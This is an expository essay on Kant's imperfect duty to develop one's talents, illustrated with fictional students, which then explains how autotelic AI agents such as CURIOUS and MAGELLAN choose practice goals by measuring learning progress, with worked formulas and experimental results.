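**Latitude** is the freedom a duty leaves in deciding how, and how much, to act for a required end. Kant derives it from the claim that ethics gives laws for maxims. A law that commands only that a person have a certain maxim cannot also specify which acts she must perform, or how many.

Hanna, who is eighteen, has a place at a medical school and another at a conservatoire. Kant's duty to develop one's natural capacities does not determine which she should accept. She may choose medicine because hospital life appeals to her, or music because she cannot bear to give up the violin, without working out which would develop her further. Either choice will leave some of her abilities unused, and that is not wrong. But she may not turn down both places and live on her grandmother's money on the principle that she will develop none of her abilities.

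Kant uses algebra to compare ways of responding to such a duty. Fulfilling it has merit (+*a*). Failing to fulfil it is usually a lack of merit (0), and becomes a demerit (−*a*) only when the person makes it her principle not to comply. If Hanna goes to medical school and works hard at anatomy because she thinks she ought to develop her abilities, she earns merit. If she has the same aim but wastes her first year out of laziness, she shows what Kant calls *Untugend*, a lack of moral strength. If she adopts the principle of developing nothing, she has a vice.

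These values do not apply to strict duties such as paying a debt. Someone who pays what she owes earns no merit for it, though Kant allows merit for paying out of reverence for other people's rights.

An observer may be unable to tell whether Hanna simply wasted a year or did so on principle, and given Kant's doubts about self-knowledge, she may not be sure herself. Kant offers no test for telling the two apart, but one would presumably look at what else she does, such as whether she takes an easy opportunity to catch up. If she had spent ten years intending to start next month, it would be hard to believe that developing her capacities was still one of her ends.

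Interpreters disagree about how much freedom latitude gives. Kant says it permits us only to limit one maxim of duty by another, not to make exceptions to the maxim. For example, love of one's parents may limit what one does for neighbours in general. On the "rigorist" interpretation, Hanna may spend August on the beach only if some other duty, such as looking after her health, gives her a reason to. On the "latitudinal" interpretation, she may go because she feels like it, provided that she keeps the end of developing her abilities. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (2025) defends the latitudinal view. It grants that Kant's texts offer some support to both sides, but argues that certain passages clearly favour latitude, that many of the passages rigorists cite can also be read latitudinally, and that this reading fits better with the rest of Kant's theory.

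For natural perfection, at least, the latitudinal view seems right. Kant says in §20 that the law fixes neither the kind nor the degree of the action, and a rigorist would have to justify every free evening by another duty. Kant's remark about exceptions can be read in a way that fits the latitudinal view. Hanna would make an exception to her *maxim* if, for August, she gave up the end of developing herself. She can keep that end while lying on the beach, just as she can while asleep.

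Kant also says that a person's virtue is more perfect the closer she comes to treating a duty with latitude as a strict one. If Hanna practised through August as though she had promised someone she would, he would admire her for it. His admiration is easier to understand if the duty left her free to go to the beach instead.

Some critics reject the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties because it seems to misclassify certain duties of aid. A passer-by who sees a child drowning does not appear to have any latitude. *In Defense of (Kantian) Imperfect Duty* (Hope, 2026) argues that this common objection fails, and warns against confusing Kant's criteria with other distinctions with the same name. One could object similarly about self-development. If Hanna becomes a surgeon, she surely may not let her skills decline because she has taken up gardening. But she owes this competence to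 her patients, whom she has undertaken to treat. She could retire and let her surgical skills decline, as long as she did not resolve to neglect all her capacities.

### The idle man with a talent

Kant's best-known argument for the duty is the third of four examples in the *Groundwork*. In Stephen Orr's very literal translation, *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, a well-off man has a talent that some cultivation could make useful for all kinds of purposes. He asks whether his maxim of neglecting his gifts agrees with duty as well as with his taste for amusement.

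Kant illustrates universal neglect of talents with the inhabitants of the South Seas, who he supposes devote their lives to idleness and enjoyment. This is a poor example, since Pacific islanders were expert navigators who crossed huge stretches of open ocean. But Kant's argument requires only that universal neglect be conceivable. He claims that the man who neglects his talents still cannot *will* such neglect to be a law of nature, or an instinct implanted in everyone, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his capacities. Kant says they are useful to him and given to him for all sorts of possible purposes.

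The reasoning seems to be as follows:

1. A rational being sets ends and wills the means to them.
2. Developed capacities are means to all kinds of ends that he might set.
3. He therefore wills that his capacities be developed.
4. If neglect were a law of nature, his capacities would remain undeveloped.
5. He therefore cannot consistently will that neglect be a law of nature.

Step 3 is too strong as Kant words it. Nobody can develop *all* their capacities, and Hanna cannot fit in even two. Kant could claim only that a rational being wills the development of a good range of them. The more serious difficulty is that willing an end commits a person only to the means to *that* end. The idle man wants comfort and amusement and already has the means to both. It is unclear why he must also will the means to ends he might have set but hasn't.

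The reference to instinct may help here. In ordinary life, an idle man who gets bored at forty can change his mind and take lessons. In the world he is supposed to will, a natural instinct would keep him idle. He would have to will that he could never take up a demanding end, whatever he came to think of his life. This is stranger than willing to spend an afternoon idle, and someone who regards his ends as open to revision has a reason not to will it.

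Another reading finds the contradiction in the idle man's dependence on cooks, builders and doctors, who have all developed their abilities. If nobody did so, he would lose the very comforts for which he neglects his own abilities. This reading has the advantage of relying on ends he actually has, but it does not fit the text well, since Kant refers to the capacities "in him" rather than to other people's. It would also make the idle man a freeloader who wrongs the people whose work he lives on. That may be true, but Kant wanted to show that the man owes something to himself.

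### Natural purposes and prudence

When Kant says that capacities are "given" to a person for various purposes, he seems to assume that nature has purposes and that people should respect them. He is more explicit when he returns to the example a few pages later, writing that humanity contains predispositions to greater perfection and that these belong to nature's end for humanity. Few readers today will accept that nature intends Ruth's ear for any purpose. Even if it evolved for some function, she does nothing wrong by declining to use it for that function.

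In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* (2022), Daniel Muñoz notes that a striking number of Kant's arguments about duties to oneself rely on natural law. In the *Groundwork*, for example, Kant objects that a man who kills himself out of self-love turns a feeling against its natural function, which is to promote life. Muñoz also cites Kant's condemnation of sex between people of the same sex as an "unnatural use" of the body. This example shows how unreliable such arguments are, because Kant declares a choice made by consenting adults a crime without considering whether it might be theirs to make.

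Kant's argument about talents does not need natural purposes. Without the word "given", he can still claim that capacities are *useful* for all sorts of ends, which is true wherever they came from. In §19 he even contrasts natural instinct with the freedom through which a person should determine the extent of her powers. Some of the older way of thinking remains, as the same paragraph ends by demanding that she be adequate to the final purpose of her existence, but the argument from usefulness does not depend on that phrase.

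Without natural purposes, though, the argument looks more like advice to learn a few things because people do not know what they will want. Kant describes this reasoning elsewhere in the *Groundwork*, where he says that parents have their children learn many things because nobody can tell which ends the children will adopt. He classes this under imperatives of skill, which are hypothetical, and complains that parents take so much trouble over it that they neglect to teach their children which ends are worth having. Twelve years later, in the Doctrine of Virtue, he bases a moral maxim on nearly the same uncertainty.

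Kant thinks people have a duty to develop their abilities even when prudence gives them little reason to. For example, a rich, healthy man of seventy might have liked the same three amusements since he was thirty, and be almost certain to like them until he dies. If the reason for developing one's abilities is that one may need them, he has hardly any reason to develop his.

Kant clearly did not intend this duty as prudential advice. In the *Groundwork*'s example of the false promise, he says that the borrower's principle may be quite consistent with his future well-being, and that the question is whether it is right. The idle man faces the same kind of question, about what he can will as a rational being. But Kant must then explain why a rational being "necessarily" wills developed capacities, if not because he expects to use them, and the example of the idle man does not explain this.

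### The argument from humanity

The Doctrine of Virtue gives a better explanation of this duty, based on humanity in Kant's technical sense, the power to set oneself an end. Kant argues in section VIII that reason requires a person to treat this power in herself as an end, so she has a duty to make herself worthy of it by acquiring or increasing her ability to achieve all sorts of possible ends. He adds that cultivation is what raises the animal to a human being.

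On this account, Leo owes it to himself, as someone who can set ends, to develop his abilities. This duty does not depend on his settled tastes, and it holds even if he never sets another end.

A critic may object that the power to *set* ends is different from the power to *achieve* them. Someone who decides to watch television sets an end as well as any concert pianist does. Piano lessons would give that person a new skill without improving their ability to set ends.

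Kant can answer with his distinction between choice and wish. Before Ruth has learned to play, she can wish to perform the impromptu tonight but cannot make it her end, because she knows that nothing she does would bring it about. After some years of practice, she can choose to perform it. New skills therefore enlarge the range of ends that a person can set. This is a good answer, and it explains why bodily training belongs to the duty as much as logic does.

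It is harder to explain why Ruth should enlarge that range at all. Kant concedes in the *Groundwork* that someone who neglects her talents may still be preserving humanity in her own person, but says she fails to further it. He needs a reason why treating something as an end includes furthering it, because a large part of respecting other people's freedom is not interfering with it.

One reply is that neglect does more harm than this suggests. Kant writes of talents rusting, and memory, judgement and muscles do get worse without use, so preserving a person's powers may take some effort. A duty to preserve them would oblige Leo to keep his mind active, but it would not oblige Hanna to learn anatomy. To require that of her, Kant has to treat humanity as something to realise by exercising and extending it.

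Resting the argument on humanity's great *value* creates a different problem. Everyone has reason to promote what is valuable wherever they can do the most good, so Ruth might do better to pay for lessons for three gifted children than to take any herself. Kant wants each person to have a duty to develop her own capacities, and the value of capacities in general does not establish one. He would have to add his claim that a person cannot make another's perfection her end, which is hard to defend in the case of skills.

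### Development without advantage

Kant holds that people must develop their capacities whether or not they benefit from doing so. In section V he says that reason commands this absolutely, rather than merely advising it as a means to their other purposes. In §19 he considers the possibility that cultivation brings no advantage and that, if Rousseau was right, people might be better off in the rough simplicity of an uncivilised life. He does not try to refute Rousseau here, because the duty would stand even then.

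Once Ruth has trained her ear, she may no longer enjoy amateur concerts. If she had taken up music only to increase her enjoyment, this loss would count against continuing. On Kant's view, her reason for developing her abilities still holds, though the duty leaves her latitude to develop different ones.

Ruth's happiness still matters indirectly. Kant observes that pain, poverty and adversity are strong temptations to neglect one's duty, so a person may have an indirect duty to secure her own health and a decent income. In that case her morality is the end, and her well-being is a permitted means of protecting it. If practising made Ruth so wretched that she began to treat other people badly, Kant could tell her to stop for that reason.

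It is puzzling that a duty to acquire means does not depend on any benefit from them. A fire brigade offers a partial comparison. Its members ought to train even in a year without fires, and such a year is not wasted. But if fires became impossible, they would have nothing to train for. Similarly, Ruth's duty does not depend on her abilities proving useful, but it does seem to depend on there being ends for which she *could* use them. It would be absurd to expect someone with an hour to live to spend it studying a language. Kant never says otherwise, and he refers throughout to possible ends, which suggests that he would agree.

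### Brink's perfectionist reading

Perfectionism is the view that a good human life consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. Kant criticised earlier perfectionists, but his duty of self-perfection has much in common with their ideal. Brink (2019), in *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, argues that the best version of perfectionism can answer Kant's criticisms, and that one can interpret Kant's ethics as a version of perfectionism.

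Kant objected that perfectionists can produce only hypothetical imperatives. Someone told to develop herself because this would make her a better specimen of humanity might reply that she has no interest in being a good specimen. Brink accepts this objection to perfectionists who start from human beings as a biological category. But he finds that Aristotle, John Stuart Mill and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green start from the idea of a person as a rational agent. Demands based on rational agency can be categorical because they apply to people capable of acting for reasons, whatever those people want.

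This suggests a good replacement for nature's purposes. The idle man's talents would matter because he is an agent who can use them in a life he directs, whether or not nature gave them to him for a purpose. Brink also thinks the importance of autonomy explains why people should aim at their own perfection but at the happiness of others.

Brink acknowledges a worry for both Kantians and perfectionists that the appeal to rational nature is empty or incomplete. Ruth exercises rational agency whether she is playing Schubert, doing the choir's accounts or planning a burglary. If she asks what perfecting that agency involves, she may learn only that she should become better at pursuing ends, not which ends are worth pursuing. Brink says perfectionists can respond by explaining apparently independent goods in terms of rational agency, or can concede that there are other goods and still give perfection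 an important place among them.

The worry is less damaging to Kant than it looks, because he does not use natural perfection to determine which ends are good. He uses the universal-law test and the duty to promote other people's happiness for that, and he deliberately leaves the choice among permissible abilities open. But the worry is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a complete account of the good life in his duty of self-perfection.

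### Whether anyone can owe a duty to themselves

Many philosophers have thought that a duty to oneself makes no sense. If Ruth owes her sister fifty pounds, her sister can cancel the debt. If Ruth owes something to herself, she must be able to cancel that debt too, and a duty she can cancel whenever she likes does not bind her.

Kant begins his discussion of duties to oneself with this difficulty. He answers that a person can regard herself in two ways, as a natural being with inclinations and as a being with inner freedom, whose reason gives laws. The humanity in Ruth binds her choice, so she has no authority to cancel by choice what reason requires. He also argues that if there were no duties to oneself, there would be no duties at all, since even when Ruth has a duty to someone else, her own reason binds her.

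Kant's warning does not show that a person owes any duties *to* herself, even if every duty binds her *through* her own reason. For example, Ruth's reason binds her to repay the fifty pounds, but she owes the money to her sister.

Kant has a better reply to the point about cancelling, which assumes that anyone who is owed a duty can waive it. He rejects this assumption even for duties between different people. In his discussion of respect, he says that each person has a claim to other people's respect which she cannot give up. If Ruth told the choir to treat her with contempt, they would still have to respect her. So the duty of self-development could still be owed to someone even though nobody can waive it.

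Whether Ruth owes the duty *to herself* remains an open question. In §16, Kant says that people often mistake a duty *regarding* something for a duty *to* it. He thinks we should be grateful to an old horse or a house dog for its service, but only as a duty to ourselves regarding the animal. A critic can apply the same distinction to Ruth. Perhaps she has a duty regarding her abilities, but owes it to other people, or to no one in particular.

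Kant explains in the same section that having a duty to a person means being morally constrained by that person's will. His case therefore depends on whether Ruth's rational will can constrain her choice in this way. Readers who find the division between rational will and choice artificial can still accept that she ought to develop herself, but they would no longer describe this as something she owes.

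### Johnson's alternative

In *Self-Improvement*, Johnson (2011) defends a duty of self-improvement that each person owes to herself, but he rejects Kant's two main ways of arguing for it, which are to derive it from the universal-law test and to rest it ultimately on the supposed value of humanity. He proposes that people who respect both themselves and others would, in the right circumstances, accept a principle of self-improvement and treat each person's duty as owed to herself.

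The second part of this proposal gives a new answer to the question of who is owed the duty, without dividing Ruth into a part that binds and a part that obeys. She owes the duty to herself because respectful people would agree to that arrangement. If she owed it to her neighbours to develop her talents, they could complain whenever they heard her watching television. People who respected themselves would hardly give their neighbours the standing to complain about this, and they would not ask for it themselves if they respected others.

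Treating the duty as owed to oneself also helps answer the objection, which Johnson addresses, that a duty of self-improvement is too moralistic. Many people dislike the idea that a woman who spends her evenings on the sofa is doing something *wrong*, partly because they dislike the thought of other people scolding her. If she owes the duty to herself, other people have no claim of their own on her, however sure they are that she ought to be practising.

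The first part of the proposal, that respectful people would accept the principle, depends on what self-respect includes. If they accept it because they expect to need their abilities, the objection about prudence applies again, and Leo can opt out. If they accept it because their rational nature is valuable, Johnson is relying on an argument that he rejects. He needs self-respect to involve taking one's own capacities seriously without depending on either reason. This is a plausible description of many people. Someone who lets every ability go to waste, and doesn't care, often seems to think too little of himself.

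But Leo might disagree. He stands up for his rights, keeps his promises and never grovels, and he may see no lack of self-respect in enjoying his three amusements. The phrase "in the right circumstances" also makes Johnson's principle sound more conditional than Kant's. Kant claimed that reason requires everyone to adopt this end, even when pursuing it would bring no advantage.

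## How learning-progress and competence objectives work

Kant leaves Hanna to decide which of her abilities to develop. An autotelic agent also has more goals than it can practise at once, and some of them may be impossible. Systems such as CURIOUS use a formula to choose what to practise next, based on how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each goal.

### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent learns by repeating a cycle, which Colas and colleagues set out as pseudo-code in their survey of such agents. For the cube-pushing arm, it goes roughly as follows:

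1. *Choose a goal.* The agent observes the starting state and draws a goal from its goal space, such as "cube on the spot to the left".
2. *Act.* The policy produces movements for that goal until the attempt ends. Suppose the arm knocks the cube to the right by mistake.
3. *Store the outcome.* The program saves the movements and their results in memory.
4. *Relabel.* The program takes stored attempts and swaps the original goal for another, often one that the attempt happened to achieve. The failed push to the left becomes a successful push to the right.
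5. *Compute the reward.* The success function for the new goal assigns a reward to each stored movement.
6. *Update the policy.* Training makes movements that led to reward more likely when the agent next has that goal.
7. *Update the goal chooser.* The record of successes and failures changes how often the agent will draw each goal.

Researchers call the relabelling step hindsight learning. Ruth does something similar if she reaches for a C on the piano, hits an E, and remembers where the E is. Early in training the arm almost never achieves the goal it was given, so without relabelling nearly every attempt would earn the same low reward and the policy would have little to learn from. But relabelling requires the program to calculate the reward for goals that the arm was not pursuing, which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent cannot do because it has no access to its reward function.

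Besides the policy, Colas and colleagues list four things that an autotelic agent could learn:

- the *goal representation*, or how to encode a goal such as "cube on the left spot" in numbers;
- the *goal space*, or which goals there are to choose among;
- the *goal distribution*, or how often to choose each one;
- the *success function*, or what counts as achieving each one.

Simple autotelic agents learn only one of four components, the goal distribution, and their designers supply the other three. Colas and colleagues found only a few systems that learn all four.

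Colas and colleagues also apply the word "autotelic" generously. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, automatically sets the balance between game score and an exploration bonus at the start of each episode. Its makers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues suggest that Agent57 becomes autotelic, without any change to the program, if one counts the mechanism that sets the balance as part of the agent.

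### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) tested their algorithm on a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. They sorted its goals into four modules: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking a cube up and placing it at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. Each module contains infinitely many goals, because the target can be anywhere within range. The algorithm first chooses a module and then draws a target from it at random, so learning progress influences only the choice of module.

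To measure progress, the program needs an estimate of competence. In about one attempt in ten, the arm tests itself on a random module and target, without the random noise that the program otherwise adds to its movements for the sake of exploration. Competence on a module M is the share of successes in the last 300 tests:

C(M) = successes in the last 300 tests of M / 300

Learning progress is the difference between this figure and the one for the 300 tests before:

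LP(M) = C(M) now − C(M) 300 tests ago

If the arm succeeded in 120 of 300 pushing tests and then in 210 of the next 300, its competence rose from 0.40 to 0.70, so its learning progress on pushing is 0.30.

The program then chooses each module with probability

p(M) = e/N + (1 − e) × |LP(M)| / sum of |LP| over all modules

Here N is the number of modules and e is the share of choices made at random. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a loss of 0.30 counts as much as a gain of 0.30.

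Suppose that e is 0.2 and that |LP| is 0.02 for reaching, 0.30 for pushing, 0.10 for picking and placing, and 0 for stacking. Random selection gives each module a probability of 0.2/4 = 0.05. The formula divides the remaining 0.8 in proportion to the |LP| values, which sum to 0.42. Pushing gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30/0.42, or about 0.62. In the experiments e was 0.4, which would lower pushing to about 0.53.

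Now suppose the arm's competence at reaching drops from 0.95 to 0.65. Then |LP| for reaching rises to 0.30 and the sum rises to 0.70.

| Module | Absolute progress at first | Probability of practice | Absolute progress after forgetting | Probability of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Push | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pick and place | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
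| Stack | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The arm now practises reaching as often as pushing. If the formula counted only gains, reaching would get just the 0.05 that every module receives by chance, and the arm might keep getting worse at it.

Progress is zero whether the arm has mastered a module, the module is still too hard, or the arm has stopped improving halfway. Stacking gets 0.05 in the example because the arm has never managed it, and reaching would get the same if the arm did it perfectly every time. Without the random share, a module with no progress would never come up again, and the program could not discover that the arm had become ready for it.

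How practice is divided depends only on the relative size of the figures. If pushing improved by 0.001 and nothing else changed, pushing would get 0.85 of the practice. Small figures are also unreliable. When the arm reaches its target 95% of the time, luck alone typically makes two sets of 300 tests differ by about 0.02, so the 0.02 for reaching in the example may not be progress. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving average is also slow, so the arm keeps practising some modules after mastering them.

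Learning progress affects what the arm learns from past attempts as well as what it tries, because the program uses the same probabilities when it trains the policy from memory. If pushing has a probability of 0.62, about 62% of each batch of stored movements goes towards training on pushing goals, whatever the arm was attempting when it made them.

A simpler rule would be to practise whatever the arm gets right about half the time. Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that this fails when success depends on luck. If the cube fell through a trapdoor at random in half of all attempts, the arm's success rate would stay near 0.5 however much it practised. The arm would keep practising this goal under the simpler rule, even though its learning progress would be close to zero.

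### Learning phases, distractors and forgetting

In the five runs that Colas and colleagues plotted, the CURIOUS arm always learned to reach first and to push second. In some runs it then learned to pick and place before it learned to stack, in others it did the reverse, and in others it learned both together. Chance events early in training could decide what the arm worked on next, because a few lucky successes on one module raised its learning progress, which led the arm to practice that module more and so succeed more often.

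These phases do not show that choosing goals by progress helps, because an arm that practised at random would also learn easy things before hard ones. To test whether it does, the researchers compared CURIOUS with an otherwise identical program that chose modules at random, running each ten times.

One experiment included goals that the arm could not achieve, such as pushing cubes that moved at random beyond its reach. The arm had four achievable modules and zero, four or seven of these distractors. With seven distractors, the program that chose modules at random spent 7/11 of its practice, about 64%, on impossible goals. The advantage of CURIOUS grew with the number of distractors, as one would expect if progress-based choice mainly keeps the agent from wasting time.

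Related work supports that interpretation. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017) studied agents that learn to use tools, including a real humanoid robot that moves joysticks to control a toy. They found that choosing groups of goals at random can work surprisingly well, especially when there are no distractors.

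In a single run, the arm's competence at picking and placing fell after about 80,000 episodes, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. One neural network handles all the modules, so training on some of them can make it forget some of what it has learned about others. As competence fell, absolute learning progress (|LP|) rose, and the program gave the module more practice. This run illustrates the mechanism but does not compare it with any alternative.

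The researchers could not cause forgetting at will, so they compared the programs after a simulated sensor fault. After 237,500 episodes, they shifted the perceived position of the second cube by 0.05 units, the largest error allowed in a successful push. Performance on one of the four modules collapsed, and the average success rate fell by about a quarter. CURIOUS needed 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of its earlier performance, while the random program needed 78,000. This difference is substantial, and it was not due to impossible goals, because there were none. However, the test involved a sudden failure on one module, which is easier to detect than a slow decline across several.

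### MAGELLAN and goals written in language

CURIOUS works with a handful of modules because somebody has sorted the goals into groups that the arm learns together. Such sorting is much harder for goals stated in ordinary language, which can number in the thousands. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built an agent on a language model and trained it to predict its own competence, so that it would not need such groups.

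The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text-only world. The agent reads an instruction and a list of the objects around it, then chooses actions such as going to, grasping or releasing an object. A seed needs water to grow, a baby herbivore needs a grown plant, and a baby carnivore needs a grown herbivore. Growing a lion therefore takes at least ten actions in the right order.

A goal in Little-Zoo combines an instruction with a particular set of objects. Of the 25,000 training goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water. Another 16% required only grasping something, and about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

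Counting successes goal by goal, as CURIOUS does for its modules, is impractical here. If the agent spread 500,000 attempts evenly over 25,000 goals, each goal would get 20, which is too few to detect a change in the success rate. MAGELLAN instead learns a function that estimates the probability of success for any goal. The language model processes the goal, and a small neural network converts the model's internal representation of it into that probability. The program trains this estimator on the outcomes of the most recent 5,000 attempts.

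Language models tend to represent similar sentences in similar ways. So if the agent learns to grow carrots, the estimator can also raise its prediction for tomatoes, even if the agent has never tried to grow them.

To calculate progress, the program keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator and gives the same goal to the oldest and the newest:

|LP(g)| = |C(g) from the newest version − C(g) from the oldest version|

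If the oldest version predicts 0.2 for growing a tomato and the newest predicts 0.6, the agent's estimated progress on that goal is 0.4. The program then chooses goals in proportion to their estimated progress, except for a share chosen at random, which falls from 100% to 20%. Unlike CURIOUS, MAGELLAN can estimate progress on a goal the agent has never practised, because it compares two predictions rather than two sets of results.

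Gaven and colleagues compared this with four other ways of estimating progress. One pauses training at intervals to test the agent on every goal. Another records the results of ordinary practice separately for each goal. The other two apply these methods to groups of goals that an expert defined in advance, including one group for all the impossible goals. Regular testing is accurate but so demanding that the researchers did not run the goal-by-goal version, and assumed for the comparison that it made no errors.

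In the main experiment, the researchers trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs for each method. They left out the two methods that rely on regular testing and added an agent that chose goals at random. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories: grasping, plants, herbivores and carnivores. The agent with expert groups learned even faster. When it chose at random, it chose among groups rather than single goals, so it seldom picked an impossible goal.

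The researchers also tested the predictions on goals the agents had not seen in training. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the separate records, which start every new goal at zero. MAGELLAN's average error rose to 0.30 for carnivores because it overestimated how well the agent would handle new examples.

Another test replaced all the training goals with new ones partway through. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the expert groups. But when the agent had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress on anything else, the estimates didn't help it choose among the new goals, and it found the next learnable ones sooner with the expert groups.

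The estimator works only if training can reshape the language model's representations. When the researchers kept them frozen, the agent got no further than growing plants. When the policy and the estimator shared one set of trainable weights, the agent learned to grow herbivores but not carnivores, and the estimator grouped the carnivore goals with the impossible ones.

Gaven and colleagues used a small language model, with about 250 million parameters, and they advise against generalising from their results to open-ended learning in the real world. Little-Zoo also suits their method unusually well, because its goals fall into a few families and every goal in a family has the same recipe. Success at one goal is therefore good evidence about the others in its family. In many real activities, goals with similar descriptions differ greatly in difficulty. "Play the first page" and "play the second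 page" look alike, but Ruth may find one far harder than the other.

### Progress chooses the goal, and success earns the reward

In agents like these, the part that chooses goals is rewarded for making progress, but the policy, which controls the agent's behaviour once it has a goal, is not.

In CURIOUS, the policy gets a reward of 0 when the cube is close enough to its target and −1 when it is not. In MAGELLAN, it gets 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise. Learning progress is not part of either reward and affects only which goals the program selects and, in CURIOUS, which stored movements it trains on.

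In the general architecture that Forestier and colleagues describe, the program calculates two separate numbers after each attempt. The first measures how well the attempt achieved the chosen goal, and the program uses it to improve the agent's behaviour. The second measures how worthwhile it was to choose that goal, for example by the progress that resulted, and the program uses it to improve the choice of goals. They call the second number an "intrinsic reward", which probably explains some of the confusion.

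Once the arm has mastered pushing, a successful push still earns the policy the maximum reward, but the arm gets fewer pushing goals because its success rate at pushing has stopped changing.

Some earlier designs did reward the agent for progress itself. According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, the idea of motivating machines by learning progress dates from the 1990s, when it meant progress in *prediction*. It is usually traced to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. Suppose a robot arm rewarded this way predicts where a cube will land after each nudge, and practice reduces its average error from ten centimetres to six. It earns a reward for the four centimetres of improvement. Once it can predict perfectly where the cube will land, nudging the cube earns nothing, and the policy itself learns to do something else. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding progress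 in competence as well.

If designers rewarded a policy for progress in competence, it would get no reward for a skill it already performed reliably, however useful the skill was. If they used the absolute value of progress instead, the policy might gain reward by losing a skill and learning it again. CURIOUS avoids this problem because its policy gains nothing from a drop in competence. Its goal chooser does respond to such drops, but it only applies a formula to past results and cannot plan to cause one.

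*LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 paper on agents built from large language models, draws a related contrast between older work on curiosity, in which designers attached internal rewards to individual actions, and language models, which can write out a whole goal in words. The agent described in the paper takes in a user's prompts and feedback but sets its own task. Such an agent may choose its goals without measuring learning progress.

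### When progress is a poor guide

Choosing goals by learning progress can be short-sighted. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when the best choice is simply the task that will improve most with the next round of practice. It is the best choice if three conditions hold: every task matters equally, practising one task has no immediate effect on performance at the others, and practising it does not change how much the agent can learn later. When these conditions fail, the value of practising a task *m* has three parts:

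value(m) = importance of m × expected progress on m
+ expected progress on other tasks, weighted by their importance
+ expected progress from later practice, weighted in the same way

A rule like the one in CURIOUS estimates only the progress on *m*. In the worked example, the arm practises pushing more than twice as much as picking and placing. But if it must learn to pick cubes up before it can stack them, practising picking up may be worth more than the progress on that task alone suggests. The rule also uses past progress to predict future progress, so it has no basis for ranking two tasks at which the agent has never succeeded, even if the agent is close to learning one of them.

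Pappalardo and colleagues try to fill these gaps with a language model's general knowledge. Before training, the model uses descriptions of the tasks to estimate which ones would help with others and which skills would show that the agent is ready for a task. The program combines these estimates with learning progress to select what to practise.

Tests of the method used 256 goals in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. When only one target goal mattered, agents using the full method reached average success rates of 44% at entering the dungeon, 17% at collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% at placing a furnace. Agents guided by learning progress alone reached 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both reached about the same success rate, but agents using the full method got there sooner. Agents that practised only the target ended with a success rate of zero on all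 four.

These figures understate how well learning progress works. When only the target counts, a rule based on progress does not favour collecting 32 pieces of wood over any other side task, so the agent spreads its practice evenly until it begins to improve at the target itself. When all 256 goals counted equally, the new method sped up early learning but finished level with learning progress for an ordinary agent. It stayed ahead only for an agent that could reuse behaviour learned for one goal as a step towards another, with an average success rate of 31.3% against 25.5% for learning progress. Knowing how tasks are related is therefore most useful when the agent has a single target or can reuse its skills directly.

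*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), from the group that built MAGELLAN, is designed mainly around such reuse. It combines a language model that breaks a goal into steps with a much smaller network that carries them out. Once the small network can achieve a goal reliably, the language model can use that goal as a single step in a larger plan. Ruth does much the same when she stops thinking about each note of a scale and just plays the scale.

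In Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax, HERAKLES improved slowly at first but overtook rival systems once they had learned the easy goals. It also did well on goals it had not practised, collecting four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best rival. On one goal it had practised, making a wooden pickaxe, it did worse than a simpler system, with 47% against 75%. All the systems used MAGELLAN to choose their goals, so the results are good evidence about reusing skills but don't show whether learning progress is a good way to choose goals.

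Developers of large language models face a similar choice when they train a model on thousands of problems. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) starts from the observation that problems the model always solves, or always fails, provide no learning signal and waste computation. Its method uses the model's internal representations to arrange problems in a tree of related groups, so it can use results on some problems to judge others, as MAGELLAN does with goals. It also distinguishes how productive, how varied and how useful a selection of problems is, so a problem on which the model is improving quickly may still be of little use.

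### What the designers fix

In CURIOUS, Colas and colleagues fixed the four modules, the range of possible targets, the test for success and the rule for choosing among modules. The arm learned its policy and kept a running estimate of its competence. The rule used that estimate to set the goal distribution. They describe the hand-made modules as scaffolding for their experiments and say that a fully autonomous agent would have to build its own.

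MAGELLAN removes the need for hand-made groups of goals, but Gaven and colleagues still supplied the goals themselves, the test for success and the rule for choosing. They also chose the aim of training, which was a high success rate averaged equally over all the goals. Carta and colleagues likewise assume that HERAKLES is given its goals and rewards, and they leave generating goals to future work.

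Other systems leave more to the agent. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes a 2024 design in which a language model generates goals and writes each one as code that checks whether the agent has achieved it. Learning progress determines which of these goals the agent practises. The system thus generates its own goal space and success functions as well as a goal distribution. In preliminary experiments, it produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a comparable method. Its designers still decided that goals should be learnable and suitably difficult, and that the agent should select among them based on learning progress.

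*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that plans its own practice tasks and keeps the resulting skills in a "skill tree". It scores each possible task on breadth, depth, utility and innovation, and adds up the scores using fixed weights. The agent's language model estimates utility and innovation on a scale from 1 to 10, but it doesn't choose the weights. Each list of tasks must also cover at least four categories of skill, and every task goes through the same sequence of steps, from loading recent history to updating the tree.

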